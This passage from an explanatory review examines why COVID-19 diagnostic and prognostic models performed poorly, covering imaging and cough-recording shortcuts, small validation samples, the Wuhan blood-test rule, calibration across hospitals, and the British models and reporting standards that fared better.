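Ben Ahmed and colleagues reached similar results with different networks and mostly different images. They cropped each image to the area around the lungs, which should have removed most markers and borders. When the COVID-19 images came from Germany and the pneumonia images from the United States, the AUC was 1.00 on images from the sources used in training and 0.38 on images from other sources. In a fairer comparison, with both kinds of image from the Valencia region, the AUCs were 0.96 and 0.63. Further training on 80 images of each kind from new sources improved accuracy on those sources, but the researchers could not establish whether the model had begun to detect signs of the disease or had only learned features specific to the new sources.

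X-rays do contain some real information about COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second network to alter healthy X-rays until they resembled infected ones. The network clouded the lungs, as the disease does, and also changed the markers. Maguolo and Nanni also describe two studies with better-matched data. Castiglioni and colleagues collected their own images of infected and healthy people and reported an AUC of 0.80 on an independent test set. Tabik and colleagues reported accuracies of 97% for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones, and their network could not distinguish infected people without symptoms from healthy people. These scores are more believable than 98% for every patient, partly because accuracy falls in milder cases, which a radiologist would also find harder.

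### Detecting COVID-19 from a cough

In September 2020, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced a COVID-19 test that appeared to need only a telephone, which would have made it far more useful than one that needed an X-ray machine. For *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) invited people to record their coughs on a website and answer ten questions about their health. They trained a network on 4,256 volunteers and tested it on another 1,064. Among those who had taken an official test, it detected 98.5% of the infected and correctly cleared 94.2% of the uninfected, with an AUC of 0.97. Among people without symptoms, it detected every infection but also flagged 16.8% of the uninfected. The researchers suggested that it could screen the whole world every day at almost no cost.

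The volunteers reported their own diagnoses, which came from an official test, a doctor's opinion or their own guess. In the same paper, Laguarta and colleagues report that a network could tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs with 86% accuracy, and that earlier models had accurately predicted a person's sex. If infected and uninfected volunteers differed in language, sex or country, a network could have used those differences to tell them apart. Such a shortcut would explain the accuracy among people without symptoms more easily than audible illness would, though nobody has shown which shortcut, if any, the model used.

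Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, found that 93 similar papers had followed by July 2022, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. For their own study, part of the British government's pandemic response, they collected recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had tested positive in a laboratory. The volunteers coughed, exhaled sharply and read a sentence aloud, and the recordings of the sentence were the most informative.

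The researchers first split the volunteers at random, as most earlier teams had done, and their best model had an AUC of 0.846. They suspected that how people were recruited explained much of this score. Some volunteers came from the national Test and Trace service, where the great majority had taken a test because they felt ill. Others came from a random survey of the public, and a larger share of them were uninfected. As a result, the correlation between infection and symptoms was 0.66 among the volunteers, compared with 0.15 in a simulated random sample of the population in which 2% were infected. A model could therefore score well by detecting audible signs of illness that were not specific to COVID-19.

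To remove this advantage, Coppock and colleagues built a matched test set. They grouped people by age band, gender, route into the study, and answers about symptoms and asthma, then took equal numbers of infected and uninfected people from each group. For example, an infected woman in her forties with a cough and a sore throat would have an uninfected counterpart. Detecting the cough no longer helps, because both women have one. On this set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, the AUC fell to 0.619. Training the model on matched data as well raised it only to 0.635.

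Even the remaining 0.619 may not come from COVID-19. Further analyses suggested differences that the researchers had not measured, such as background noise or symptoms that people did not report, but were inconclusive. The 0.619 measures how much the recording adds to what people could have reported about themselves. It is not the score to expect in everyday use, because COVID-19 does cause coughs and matching removes that clue too.

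For everyday use, it is fairer to compare the sound model with a questionnaire. Coppock and colleagues built a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. A simple model using symptoms and personal details had an AUC of 0.757, and the sound model had 0.733. On another team's recordings, the gap was wider, with 0.81 for the questionnaire and 0.68 for the sound model. Combining the two in the British data gave 0.787, a small but statistically clear gain. When Coppock and colleagues weighed the infections each method would prevent against the harm of isolating people needlessly, the combination was better than the questionnaire in some settings and worse in others.

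## Why did validation not expose the weak models?

Shortcuts mostly affected models that worked from images or sounds. The prognostic models usually worked from age, vital signs and blood tests, which do help predict whether a patient will die. Many of these models were still weak, and testing should have revealed it. But Wynants and colleagues judged the analysis in 177 of the 225 external validations to be at high risk of bias, and most of the new COVID-19 models were never independently tested.

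### Too few deaths

How much a validation can show depends more on how many patients had the outcome than on the total number of patients. In the review, the median external validation of models for patients with COVID-19 had 299 patients, 42 of whom had the outcome.

Suppose such a study finds a C index of 0.80. The 42 patients with the outcome and the 257 without it make 10,794 pairs, which sounds like plenty. But the pairs overlap, since each patient with the outcome appears in 257 of them. Hanley and McNeil's formula of 1982 allows for this. With a C index of C, *d* patients with the outcome and *s* without it, the standard error is the square root of

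[C(1 − C) + (d − 1)(Q1 − C²) + (s − 1)(Q2 − C²)] / (d × s)

where Q1 = C/(2 − C) and Q2 = 2C²/(1 + C). Q1 estimates the chance that the model ranks two random patients with the outcome above one without it, and Q2 the chance that it ranks one patient with the outcome above two without it. Here Q1 is 0.667 and Q2 is 0.711, so the top line comes to 0.16 + 1.09 + 18.20 = 19.46. Dividing by 10,794 and taking the square root gives 0.042. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.72 to 0.88.

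The middle half of the C indexes that researchers reported for these models lay between 0.75 and 0.89. A typical validation therefore could not distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. Even with 100 deaths and the same death rate, the interval for the C index would run from 0.75 to 0.85.

*Development and external validation of a prediction risk model for short-term mortality* is a real case close to the median. Its external validation had 265 patients, of whom 39 died within 14 days. The paper calls the AUC of 0.825 excellent, but the interval, from 0.764 to 0.887, covers both ordinary and very good models. Hanley and McNeil's formula would give an even wider interval, because there are several ways to calculate it.

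Small samples also cause overfitting. The median sample for developing a model had 414 patients, 74 of them with the outcome, and researchers could often choose from dozens of measurements. Cross-validation or bootstrapping can correct a model's score for overfitting, but some researchers who used them did not repeat every step of building the model, so their corrected scores were probably still too high.

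*Development and validation of prognosis model of mortality risk in patients* reports a model with an AUC of 0.95 in the 292 patients used to build it and 0.61 in 13 other patients. The drop suggests overfitting, but the estimate of 0.61 is too imprecise to be of much use. AUC is calculated by comparing patients who died with patients who survived, and 13 patients can form at most 42 such pairs.

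### Patients missing from the analysis

Doctors in a crowded hospital do not order every test for every patient, so some records are incomplete. In 21% of the entries, researchers dropped everyone with an incomplete record, and in another 34% they did not mention how they handled missing data. Dropping patients wastes information and can distort the result. If doctors order a certain blood test mainly for patients who worry them, the patients with complete records will be sicker than the ward as a whole, and a model built on them may predict too many deaths.

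Some researchers also excluded patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 20 have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still in hospital. Without those 50, the death rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If five of the 50 die later, the true rate is 25%. Excluding these patients probably also makes it look easier to rank patients by risk, because those still in hospital are often neither clearly recovering nor clearly dying. Wynants and colleagues found death rates among hospital patients ranging from 8% to 46%, and list this exclusion as one of several reasons for the spread. The proper remedy is to set a time limit, such as death within 30 days, and use a statistical method that keeps patients whose outcome is still unknown. But researchers did not specify a time limit for 65% of the models for patients with the disease.

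### The Wuhan blood-test rule

Researchers in at least five other countries tested one early mortality model from China. Yan and colleagues developed it using records from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan and described it in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2020). They chose three of 74 blood tests: lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release; C-reactive protein; and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes. Doctors can apply the resulting rule without a computer. It predicts death if LDH is above 365 units per litre. Otherwise, it predicts death only if C-reactive protein is above 41.2 milligrams per litre and lymphocytes make up no more than 14.7% of white blood cells.

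Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy above 90% and wrote that their rule could predict a patient's outcome about ten days ahead. Their test set had 110 patients, of whom 13 died. *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021) reports that all the predictions of survival were correct, as were 81% of the predictions of death. The rule therefore predicted all 13 deaths and three that did not occur. Catching all 13 is impressive, but a rule that catches 80% of deaths in the long run would do the same in about one in 18 such tests.

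The result also depended on one random split. Yan and colleagues had fitted the final rule to 70% of their development patients and checked it on the other 30%. Other researchers repeated the split and the fitting 1,000 times and tried each rule on the same 110 test patients. The rules caught 62% to 100% of the deaths, with a mean of 86%, and 52% to 81% of their predictions of death were correct. The published rule was at the top of both ranges.

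The timing of the blood samples may also have helped the model pass its test. The test used each patient's latest complete sample, which could be much closer to death or discharge than to admission. Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, reanalysed the Wuhan data and divided patients at the median of each marker. The median for LDH was 328 in the first sample after admission and 261 in the last, and the median for C-reactive protein fell from 51.9 to 23.9. A cut-off that suits late samples may therefore not suit a patient who has just arrived.

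*Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) compared the rule with age alone in three public patient datasets.

| Patients | Number | Deaths | AUC, Wuhan rule | AUC, age alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 344 | 154 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Netherlands | 305 | 61 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| France, intensive care | 116 | 42 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

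Even in Wuhan, the rule's lead over age was small enough to be due to chance. In the Netherlands, the rule did clearly worse than age. The difference in France could also be due to chance, and intensive care is a hard setting for any such rule because everyone there is very ill. The comparison is also a little unfair to the rule, because it gives only a yes-or-no answer and can't rank patients within each group the way age can. Ferreira cites a test in New York that also found limited performance.

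In New Delhi, Makhija and colleagues had records for 841 patients, but only 120 had taken all three blood tests. The rule correctly predicted 22 of 25 deaths. It also predicted death for 33 of the 95 patients who survived, so only 40% of its death predictions were correct, about half the Wuhan figure. A crowded hospital most needs to sort patients with severe disease, and among those who survived, the rule correctly predicted survival for about one in three.

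The Indian laboratory also measured LDH with a different kit from the one Yan and colleagues probably used. The normal range was 240 to 480 units on the Indian kit and 135 to 250 on the other, so a healthy person in New Delhi could have a reading above the cut-off of 365 and be predicted to die. Makhija and colleagues converted the values before applying the rule, so the kit does not explain their result. But a doctor who took the cut-off from the paper might not have known to convert their readings.

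*COVID-19 Risk Stratification and Mortality Prediction in Hospitalized Indian Patients* reports that another Wuhan model also did badly in New Delhi. The model, a neural network using age and four blood measurements, was 96.5% accurate on Wuhan patients but 58% accurate in New Delhi, where many patients it predicted would die survived. One likely reason is that so many patients in the early Wuhan data had died, including 159 of the 351 used for Yan's final rule.

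Yan and several co-authors later kept the three markers but dropped the cut-offs, which they thought could mislead doctors about patients near a threshold. Their new formula estimates the probability of death, as *Do not forget interaction (2020)* had already proposed for the same markers. They developed it on 1,479 patients at Tongji Hospital and tested it at two other Chinese hospitals, one of which had four deaths among 432 patients. They acknowledged that differences between hospitals in laboratories, treatments and discharge rules could change what a score means, and that the formula needed testing in other countries.

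### Twenty-two models against age and oxygen

A model that performs poorly abroad might still be better than anything else a doctor has. To check this, Gupta, Marks and colleagues (2020) tested many models on the same patients in *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults*, the British study that Wynants and colleagues rated at low risk of bias. They searched for every model that predicted death or deterioration and was available by 5 May 2020, and rebuilt 22, including five older scores not designed for COVID-19. They could not include models whose makers had withheld the parameters, or models that needed tests the hospital did not routinely do.

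The patients were 411 consecutive adults admitted to University College Hospital in London between February and April 2020. Of these, 115 died and 180 deteriorated, meaning they died or needed more breathing support than ordinary oxygen. Gupta and colleagues also chose five single measurements in advance as a benchmark.

Age alone predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.76. No model for predicting death did better, and only two, the Xie model and an older emergency score called REMS, did as well. Oxygen saturation on arrival, measured while the patient breathed ordinary air, predicted deterioration with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.78 for the best models. Yan's rule had an AUC of 0.58, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.67, so it may have been no better than guessing, which gives 0.5. That estimate is rough because only 183 of the patients had an LDH result. For the others, Gupta and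 colleagues filled in plausible values based on the rest of each patient's record, repeated this ten times and pooled the results.

They also checked calibration, which few others had done. Wynants and colleagues found plots of predicted against observed risk for only 26% of the entries in their review, and plots that used external data for only 17%. In London, all the models that gave probabilities were poorly calibrated. The calibration slope is 1 when predictions are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. For six of nine models, it was 0.53 or lower. If a model with a slope of 0.33 is correct for patients at 50% risk, about 73% of the patients to whom it gives a 95% risk of death would die, as would about 27% of those to whom it gives a 5% risk.

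The Huang model overestimated the odds of deterioration about 70-fold. Its makers had designed it to predict a milder outcome than the one used in the London test, and that difference must account for part of the error.

Gupta and colleagues then asked whether any model would lead to better decisions. They used net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects needlessly. The penalty depends on the risk at which a doctor would treat. A doctor who treats at a 20% risk accepts four needless treatments for each necessary one, so each needless treatment subtracts a quarter of a point. Suppose 28 of 100 patients will die, and a model selects 50 patients, including 22 of those 28. The other 28 patients it selects are treated needlessly, so its net benefit is 22 − 28/4 = 15 points per 100 patients. Treating everyone would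 give 28 − 72/4 = 10. The model is therefore better than treating everyone, but the hospital gains nothing from it if selecting patients by age also gives 15.

No model was consistently better on this measure than age for predicting death or oxygen saturation for predicting deterioration. The researchers had first recalibrated every model to the London patients, so this result was not merely due to predicted risks being too high or too low on average. The study covered only one hospital, and with 115 deaths it could have missed a small advantage. Still, age and oxygen saturation are available as soon as a patient arrives, and a new model should have to outperform them. Gupta and colleagues recommended none of the 22 models for routine use on COVID-19 patients. Their search ended before the 4C Mortality Score was published, so the 22 did not include it.

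### The same model in different places

A study in one hospital cannot show how much a model's performance varies between hospitals. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) tested eight models that predict death, after excluding models built on unsuitable patients. It used individual records for 46,914 patients in 18 countries, divided into 27 groups by hospital, study or country. Death rates ranged from about 4% in a Brazilian hospital to 47% at Tongji Hospital.

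Averages across the groups are a poor guide to what a hospital should expect, so de Jong and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range in which a model's performance in a new hospital or country would probably fall. The table gives the four models that ranked patients best.

| Model | C index in its makers' validation | Average C index | Likely range in a new place | Observed deaths divided by predicted deaths | Likely range in a new place |
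|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.21 to 2.39 |
| Wang clinical model | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Xie model | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.21 to 4.28 |
| Hu model | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.41 to 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.15 to 2.48 |

Only the 4C score, which had by far the largest development sample of the four, did as well as its developers had reported. The Xie model looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, with 96 deaths for every 100 it predicted, but a new hospital using it might see anywhere from a fifth to four times the predicted number. The average also hides errors within each group, where the model overestimated the risk for high-risk patients and underestimated it for low-risk ones.

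Part of this spread comes from limited data. The researchers could test the 4C score in only six groups and the Xie model in nine, because the other datasets lacked the necessary measurements. But no model was well calibrated in every country, and de Jong and colleagues advise hospitals to recalibrate even the best ones before using them. Recalibration requires data from local patients whose outcomes are known, which a hospital doesn't have at the start of an outbreak.

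### Changes over time

A model can also lose its calibration while it is used in the same place. Suppose it correctly predicts 30 deaths among 100 patients, and a new treatment then cuts everyone's risk by a third. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same, so the C index hardly changes, but the model still predicts 30 deaths when only 20 patients die.

Treatment improved during the pandemic, and new variants changed how dangerous an infection was. Vaccination lowered many people's risk, but its protection then waned. Nearly all the data in the Wynants and de Jong studies date from before vaccines were widely used. Doctors who used a 2020 model in 2022, even a sound one, were therefore applying it to patients with different risks. De Jong and colleagues warn that good calibration in the past does not guarantee accurate predictions now.

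COVID-19 models were seldom tested on patients from later in the pandemic. *Development and evaluation of regression tree models for predicting in-hospital mortality* points out that many had no such test. It tested its own models on successive waves, using a national registry that had existed for over 25 years.

Wynants and colleagues suggest that some models may stay accurate for longer than others, though they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A model that estimates the risk of dying from COVID-19 in the general population depends on how common the virus is and who has been vaccinated. A model for patients already in hospital can use their oxygen level and other signs of severity, which may reflect some of the effect of a vaccine or a new variant.

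## Was haste the cause?

By early April 2020, researchers had already built enough COVID-19 models to fill a review, and haste is a natural explanation for the models' faults. James Rudd, a senior author of the imaging review, told the University of Cambridge that "some publications were no doubt rushed". Wynants and colleagues also accept that the earlier studies were done under severe time constraints. If haste was the main cause, prediction models built in ordinary times should be much better, and the remedy for hospitals, and for AI companies that test their systems to a deadline, would mostly be more time.

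### How much faster research became

A biomedical journal usually takes more than five months to review and publish a paper, according to *Day-to-day discovery of preprint–publication links*. In early 2020, many researchers posted their papers as preprints, before a journal had reviewed them. By the end of April there were 16,000 publications on COVID-19, more than 6,000 of them preprints.

Journals hurried too. *Global academic response to COVID‐19* (Helliwell, Bolton et al., 2020) found that early papers on the disease went from submission to acceptance in a median of 5 days, compared with 71.5 days for papers on MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research* (Jung, Di Santo et al., 2021) found a median of 13 days for clinical papers up to mid-May, compared with 110 days for older papers in the same journals. *Ivermectin repurposing for COVID-19*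 cites a study by Horbach in which 14 medical journals cut their time to publication by 49% on average, but only for papers on COVID-19.

Quality fell at the same time. Jung and colleagues paired 539 COVID-19 papers with papers of the same design that the same journals had published a year earlier, and scored both groups on standard checklists. COVID-19 cohort studies, which follow a group of patients over time, averaged 5.8 points out of 8, compared with 7.1 for the older ones. Among the COVID-19 papers, cohort studies and case series scored lower if the journal had accepted them in under 13 days. Diagnostic studies, the design closest to prediction models, showed no such difference, but the paper's figures for them are inconsistent. It counts 4 studies at low risk of bias among all 63, but 12 among a subset of 53.

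*Following the science* (Quinn, Burton and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap in four of the most prestigious medical journals. It rated 33% of the COVID-19 papers at low risk of bias, compared with 73% of other papers from the same months. Study design could explain some of the gap, because most COVID-19 papers were observational, while about half of the others were randomised trials. But among observational studies alone, the figures were still 32% and 61%.

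So the rush, or something that came with it, did lower the standard of clinical research. But hardly any of the COVID-19 papers in those four journals were about prediction models. Unreviewed preprints can't explain most of the bad models either, because only 69 of the studies in Wynants and colleagues' final version existed solely as preprints. The others had passed peer review, even if that review was quick.

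Haste better explains the failure of the imaging models. The paper introducing COVID-Net is dated 22 March 2020, 11 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Anyone could download the public image collections and start training a network the same day, without a hospital partner. In *COVID-19, AI enthusiasts, and toy datasets*, Tizhoosh and Fratesi (2020) complain that engineers and computer scientists were assembling such collections from journals and preprints without consulting a radiologist.

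A radiologist could have told the teams more than that children's lungs make a poor comparison. Tizhoosh and Fratesi point out that the American and Canadian radiology associations did not recommend X-rays or CT scans for screening or diagnosing COVID-19, partly because moving infectious patients through a scanner could spread the virus. The signs on a CT scan can also look like influenza or a drug reaction, and they change within days from hazy patches to denser ones, so a useful collection would need scans from each stage of the illness. Their article is an editorial and gives no count of the teams that lacked clinicians, but the Cambridge reviewers also describe the lack as widespread.

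### Were earlier models any better?

*Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) reviewed machine-learning models published in 2018 and 2019. The reviewers' search found nearly 25,000 articles. They screened a random tenth and identified 152 studies, most often about cancer, surgery or neurology. They used PROBAST to assess one new model from each study and 19 external validations, and rated 148 of the 171 (87%) at high risk of bias.

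| | Machine-learning models, 2018–2019 | COVID-19 prognostic models |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of bias overall | 87% | 90% |
| Too few patients or outcomes | 56% | 67% |
| Missing data handled badly | 41% | 48% |
| Overfitting not properly dealt with | 39% | 41% |
| Performance evaluated badly or incompletely | 30% | 56% |

(For the older models, the four rows on single faults leave out the external validations.)

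The first three faults are in the same order in both sets of studies, and the differences are modest. Even the gap in the last row may be smaller than it looks, because in another 60% of the older studies the researchers reported too little to judge how well they had evaluated performance. Two smaller reviews of machine learning in emergency departments, which Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite, had similar results, with 20 of 23 and 22 of 25 studies at high risk.

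The comparison is imperfect because Andaur Navarro and colleagues left out models that read images and models built only with regression, the older statistical method behind many of the COVID-19 scores. In an earlier version of the COVID-19 review, all 57 studies that used machine learning had a high risk of bias, which is clearly worse than 87%. But that version also covered diagnostic models, and 56 of the 58 newly developed diagnostic models from before the pandemic had a high risk too. The reviewers probably applied PROBAST in a similar way, though, since several of them worked on both reviews.

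A more serious difficulty is that PROBAST is too coarse to detect a decline from such a low starting point. One serious fault is normally enough for a rating of high risk of bias, so a study with one fault gets the same rating as a study with six. If 87% of models get that rating in normal times, the ratings can hardly get worse, even if the models do. The papers in Quinn and colleagues' four journals started from a much higher standard, so a decline was easy to see.

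Imaging models had more room to get worse. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite an assessment of earlier deep-learning studies of medical images, in which 58 of 81 (72%) had a high risk of bias. Among the COVID-19 imaging papers, 54 of 61 (89%) did. The two sets of studies differ in too many ways for the gap to prove much, but it is in the direction one would expect if using downloaded images and working without radiologists added to the risk of bias.

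### The rewards for new models

If most of the faults existed before the pandemic, so did their causes. Laure Wynants told MIT Technology Review that the pandemic had drawn attention to problems her field had had for some time. According to the same article, one likely cause is that academics have few career incentives to share their work or validate existing results. A researcher who builds a new model can publish it with a high score in the abstract, while one who tests somebody else's model also has to find suitable patients and may end up with nothing to report except that the model does poorly.

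The record from before 2020 fits this explanation. *Trends in the conduct and reporting of clinical prediction model development* found 579 models built from electronic health records between 2009 and 2019. The number of new models rose steeply over those years, but the share with an external validation in the same paper stayed at about 10%. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* examined 119 studies indexed in mid-2020, on all kinds of disease, and found that 100 had no external validation.

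Many researchers also made it impossible for anyone else to test their models. Hameed, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-research*, examined 98 studies that presented models in three leading radiology journals between 2013 and 2015. Only 20 gave the model's equation, without which nobody can calculate its predictions for new patients. The proportion was almost the same for the COVID-19 models, at 80 of 381.

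On external validation, the pandemic researchers may even have done better than their predecessors. Two of the 98 radiology studies included one, compared with 13 of the 61 COVID-19 imaging papers. (Roberts and colleagues had already discarded the worst-documented papers, which flatters the second figure.)

Researchers have an incentive to seek high scores even without an emergency. They commonly call an AUC "good" or "excellent" once it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, warn that such labels can become targets, so that a team with an AUC of 0.79 has a reason to keep re-analysing its data until it gets 0.80.

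This evidence shows what researchers did, but their motives can only be inferred. Poor statistical training would also produce small samples and badly handled missing data, and a team without access to another hospital's records cannot validate a model there, whatever its incentives. But neither explains why so many researchers withheld their models' equations.

### Four sound models from the same emergency

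Some teams worked fast and well. Wynants and colleagues rated three sets of new British models at low risk of bias: QCOVID, PRIEST and the 4C Deterioration model. The group that built the 4C Deterioration model also built the 4C Mortality Score, which Wynants and colleagues had called promising.

| Model | What it predicts | Patients, development | Patients, validation | Weeks from last data to publication |
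|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4C Mortality Score | Death in hospital | 35,463 | 22,361 | 10 |
| QCOVID | Catching COVID-19 and then dying or going to hospital | 6.08 million | 2.17 million | 16 |
| 4C Deterioration | Ventilation, intensive care or death | 66,705 | 8,239 | 27, to the printed issue |
| PRIEST | Death or organ support within 30 days | 11,773 | 9,118 | 30 |

The 4C Mortality Score gives points for age, sex, number of other illnesses, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, consciousness, urea (a marker of kidney function) and C-reactive protein. The maximum is 21 points, with up to 7 for age. In the validation data, 1.2% of patients with 3 points or fewer died, compared with 62% of those with 15 or more. Knight and colleagues also trained a more complex machine-learning model on the same patients, but its AUC was only 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the points score.

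They then ran 15 existing scores on the validation patients. Other researchers had built four of these for COVID-19. The best of the four had an AUC of 0.73, and the Surgisphere score, which the African federation had promoted in April, had 0.63. Two older scores for ordinary pneumonia did better than all four, with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76.

Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, used seven of the same predictors and added four, including signs of infection on a chest X-ray. They tested the model more severely, dividing Britain into nine health-service regions and setting London aside. They then left out each of the other eight in turn, fitted the model to the remaining seven, and tested it on the missing one. The final model, fitted to all eight regions, had a C index of 0.77 in London, and the number of patients who deteriorated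 there matched the number it predicted.

England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned QCOVID, a model for the general population, to help decide who needed protection from infection. *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm* lists 40 inputs, including age, ethnicity, weight, neighbourhood deprivation and many medical conditions. Clift, Coupland and colleagues developed the model on three quarters of the general practices in an existing database and tested it on the other quarter, first over the same months as the development data and then over May and June (*Living risk prediction algorithm (QCOVID) for risk of hospital admission and mortality*, 2020).

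QCOVID's C index for deaths among men was 0.93, but that does not make it a better model than the 4C score, because adults aged 19 to 100 are much easier to rank by risk than a ward of mostly elderly patients. The 5% of people with the highest predicted risk accounted for 76% of the deaths, which is a more useful figure. Clift and colleagues warn that the absolute risks depend on how widely the virus is spreading. A later external validation found that the model underestimated risk for high-risk people until researchers recalibrated it.

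PRIEST, a score introduced in *Derivation and validation of a clinical severity score for acutely ill adults* (Goodacre, Thomas and colleagues, 2021), helps emergency departments decide whom they can safely send home. It leaves out blood tests and X-rays because these keep a possibly infectious patient in the department for longer. It adds age, sex and how well patients could look after themselves to the early-warning score NEWS2. The team tested it at hospitals that had taken no part in its development and found a C index of 0.80. A score above 4 caught 98% of the patients who died or needed organ support, but it also flagged about two thirds of the other patients. *External validation of triage tools for adults with suspected COVID-19* reports that the American College of Emergency Physicians recommends the tool.

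The two 4C models also still worked in the second British wave. *Prospective validation of the 4C prognostic models for adults hospitalised with COVID-19* (Knight, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 76,588 patients from that wave. The AUC was 0.78 for death and 0.76 for deterioration. The death rate had fallen from 30% to 17%, but the Mortality Score's predictions had fallen too, because patients were arriving in better condition. The score was less accurate in some regions, and at worst the odds of death were about one and a half times what it predicted.

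### What the fast teams had ready

Both the 4C and the PRIEST teams had done much of their work years before. An international group wrote the 4C study's protocol in 2012 as a general plan for any new severe infection, with a standard form for recording each patient. The British version, one of several "sleeping" protocols that already had approval, went live on 17 January 2020, a week before Britain reported its first cases. Research nurses and medical student volunteers could fill in the same form at 260 hospitals.

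Goodacre and colleagues designed PRIEST as an influenza study after the 2009 flu pandemic and had ethical approval by June 2012. They widened it to other respiratory infections in January 2020, the government activated it on 20 March, and the team recruited its first patients six days later. They had also planned in advance for a sample of 20,000 patients, because they expected only 1% to die or need organ support, as in 2009, and wanted to see 200 such outcomes. In fact, 22% of adults died or needed organ support, so the team had far more outcomes than it needed.

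The QCOVID team had a database dating from 2002, though it had no study protocol prepared before the pandemic. The team could link the records of 10.5 million patients to test results, hospital admissions and deaths. It published its protocol before the results, and added a check of the model's performance in individual general practices after comments from reviewers.

Large datasets protected these models from overfitting. The 4C Mortality Score's development data included 11,426 deaths, compared with a few dozen in a typical COVID-19 study. The datasets could be this large partly because the models used simple predictors that hospitals were already recording. When Knight and colleagues tried the Xie model, fewer than a tenth of their patients had the necessary measurements, because British hospitals do not routinely measure lactate dehydrogenase at admission.

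Drug research also produced work that was both fast and careful. RECOVERY, a randomised trial in British hospitals, started in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. It could do so because thousands of patients entered a single trial with a simple protocol. Jung and colleagues describe RECOVERY as a landmark trial whose results came out through preprints and media releases, so early release is not in itself a sign of bad research. They also report that by 30 June 2020, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov listed 230 COVID-19 trials involving hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help. Those trials divided patients and effort among many teams, much as the hundreds of similar prediction models did.

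Preparation could not remove every delay, because building a model for a new disease requires data on patients whose outcomes are known. Nobody could have built the 4C Mortality Score in March, and it came out in September, after the first British wave was over.

### What the rush added

If haste had been the main cause, the models should have improved over time, but they hardly did. The *BMJ* reviewers had found no model at low risk of bias by July 2020, and only seven new ones by February 2021. This is a weak test because the emergency was still going on then, although the first panic had passed.

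Haste most likely made existing faults in prognostic models more common and somewhat worse. It brought many papers into a field where most work was already poor, and journals had less time to reject them. It also encouraged researchers to leave out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended, a fault that waiting would have fixed. Knight and colleagues faced the same problem in the same months and handled it by including only people admitted at least four weeks before the data cutoff. Haste probably did more harm to the imaging models, where it led teams to use whatever images were online.

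The evidence does not show how much of the failure was due to haste and how much to a shortage of patients. In early 2020 many hospitals had few cases to study. A team could have waited or pooled its records with others, but a published paper does not reveal whether the team failed to do so because of the emergency or because it wanted to publish first. The pandemic also attracted researchers from many other fields, who might have made the same mistakes even with unlimited time. The teams behind the four sound models had national data and government backing as well as preparation, so their success does not show how much a protocol alone would have helped a small group at one hospital. Comparing the same teams' models from before and during the pandemic would settle some of this, but none of these reviews did so.

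## What standards followed, and did practice improve?

Researchers who built COVID-19 models in 2020 already had guidance on how to do it well. TRIPOD, a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, had been available since 2015, and PROBAST since 2019. The TRIPOD items include the full model and how the researchers handled missing data. But most of the new prognostic models were published without an equation, and about a third of the entries in the *BMJ* review did not mention missing data. Because of unclear reporting, Wynants and colleagues could not judge the choice of participants in 19% of entries or the outcome in 24%.

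TRIPOD seems to have had little effect on reporting before the pandemic either. The share of papers that gave the model's equation was almost the same for the COVID-19 models as for the radiology models of 2013 to 2015, when TRIPOD was new or did not yet exist. The comparison is rough because the two groups differ in subject and journals, but if researchers had been using the checklist, the share should have been clearly higher five years later.

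The model developers had some excuse for not following the guidance. In early 2020, PROBAST was a year old and intended mainly for people who assess models. TRIPOD dealt mostly with regression, so a computer scientist training a neural network might not have known of it. CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging that Roberts and colleagues used to screen papers, came out only in March 2020.

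### The newer standards

| Standard | Year | Where it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | 2024 | Machine-learning research in any science | 32 items, including leakage and how far the findings generalise |
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Papers that develop or test a prediction model | 27 items, including data sources, sample size, missing data and the full model |
| CLAIM | 2020, updated 2024 | Papers on AI for medical images | 44 items, including how researchers labelled and split the images |
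| PROBAST+AI | 2025 | Judging a model, or a test of one | 34 questions on participants, predictors, outcome and analysis |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | First use by doctors on real patients | 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, including safety and intended users |
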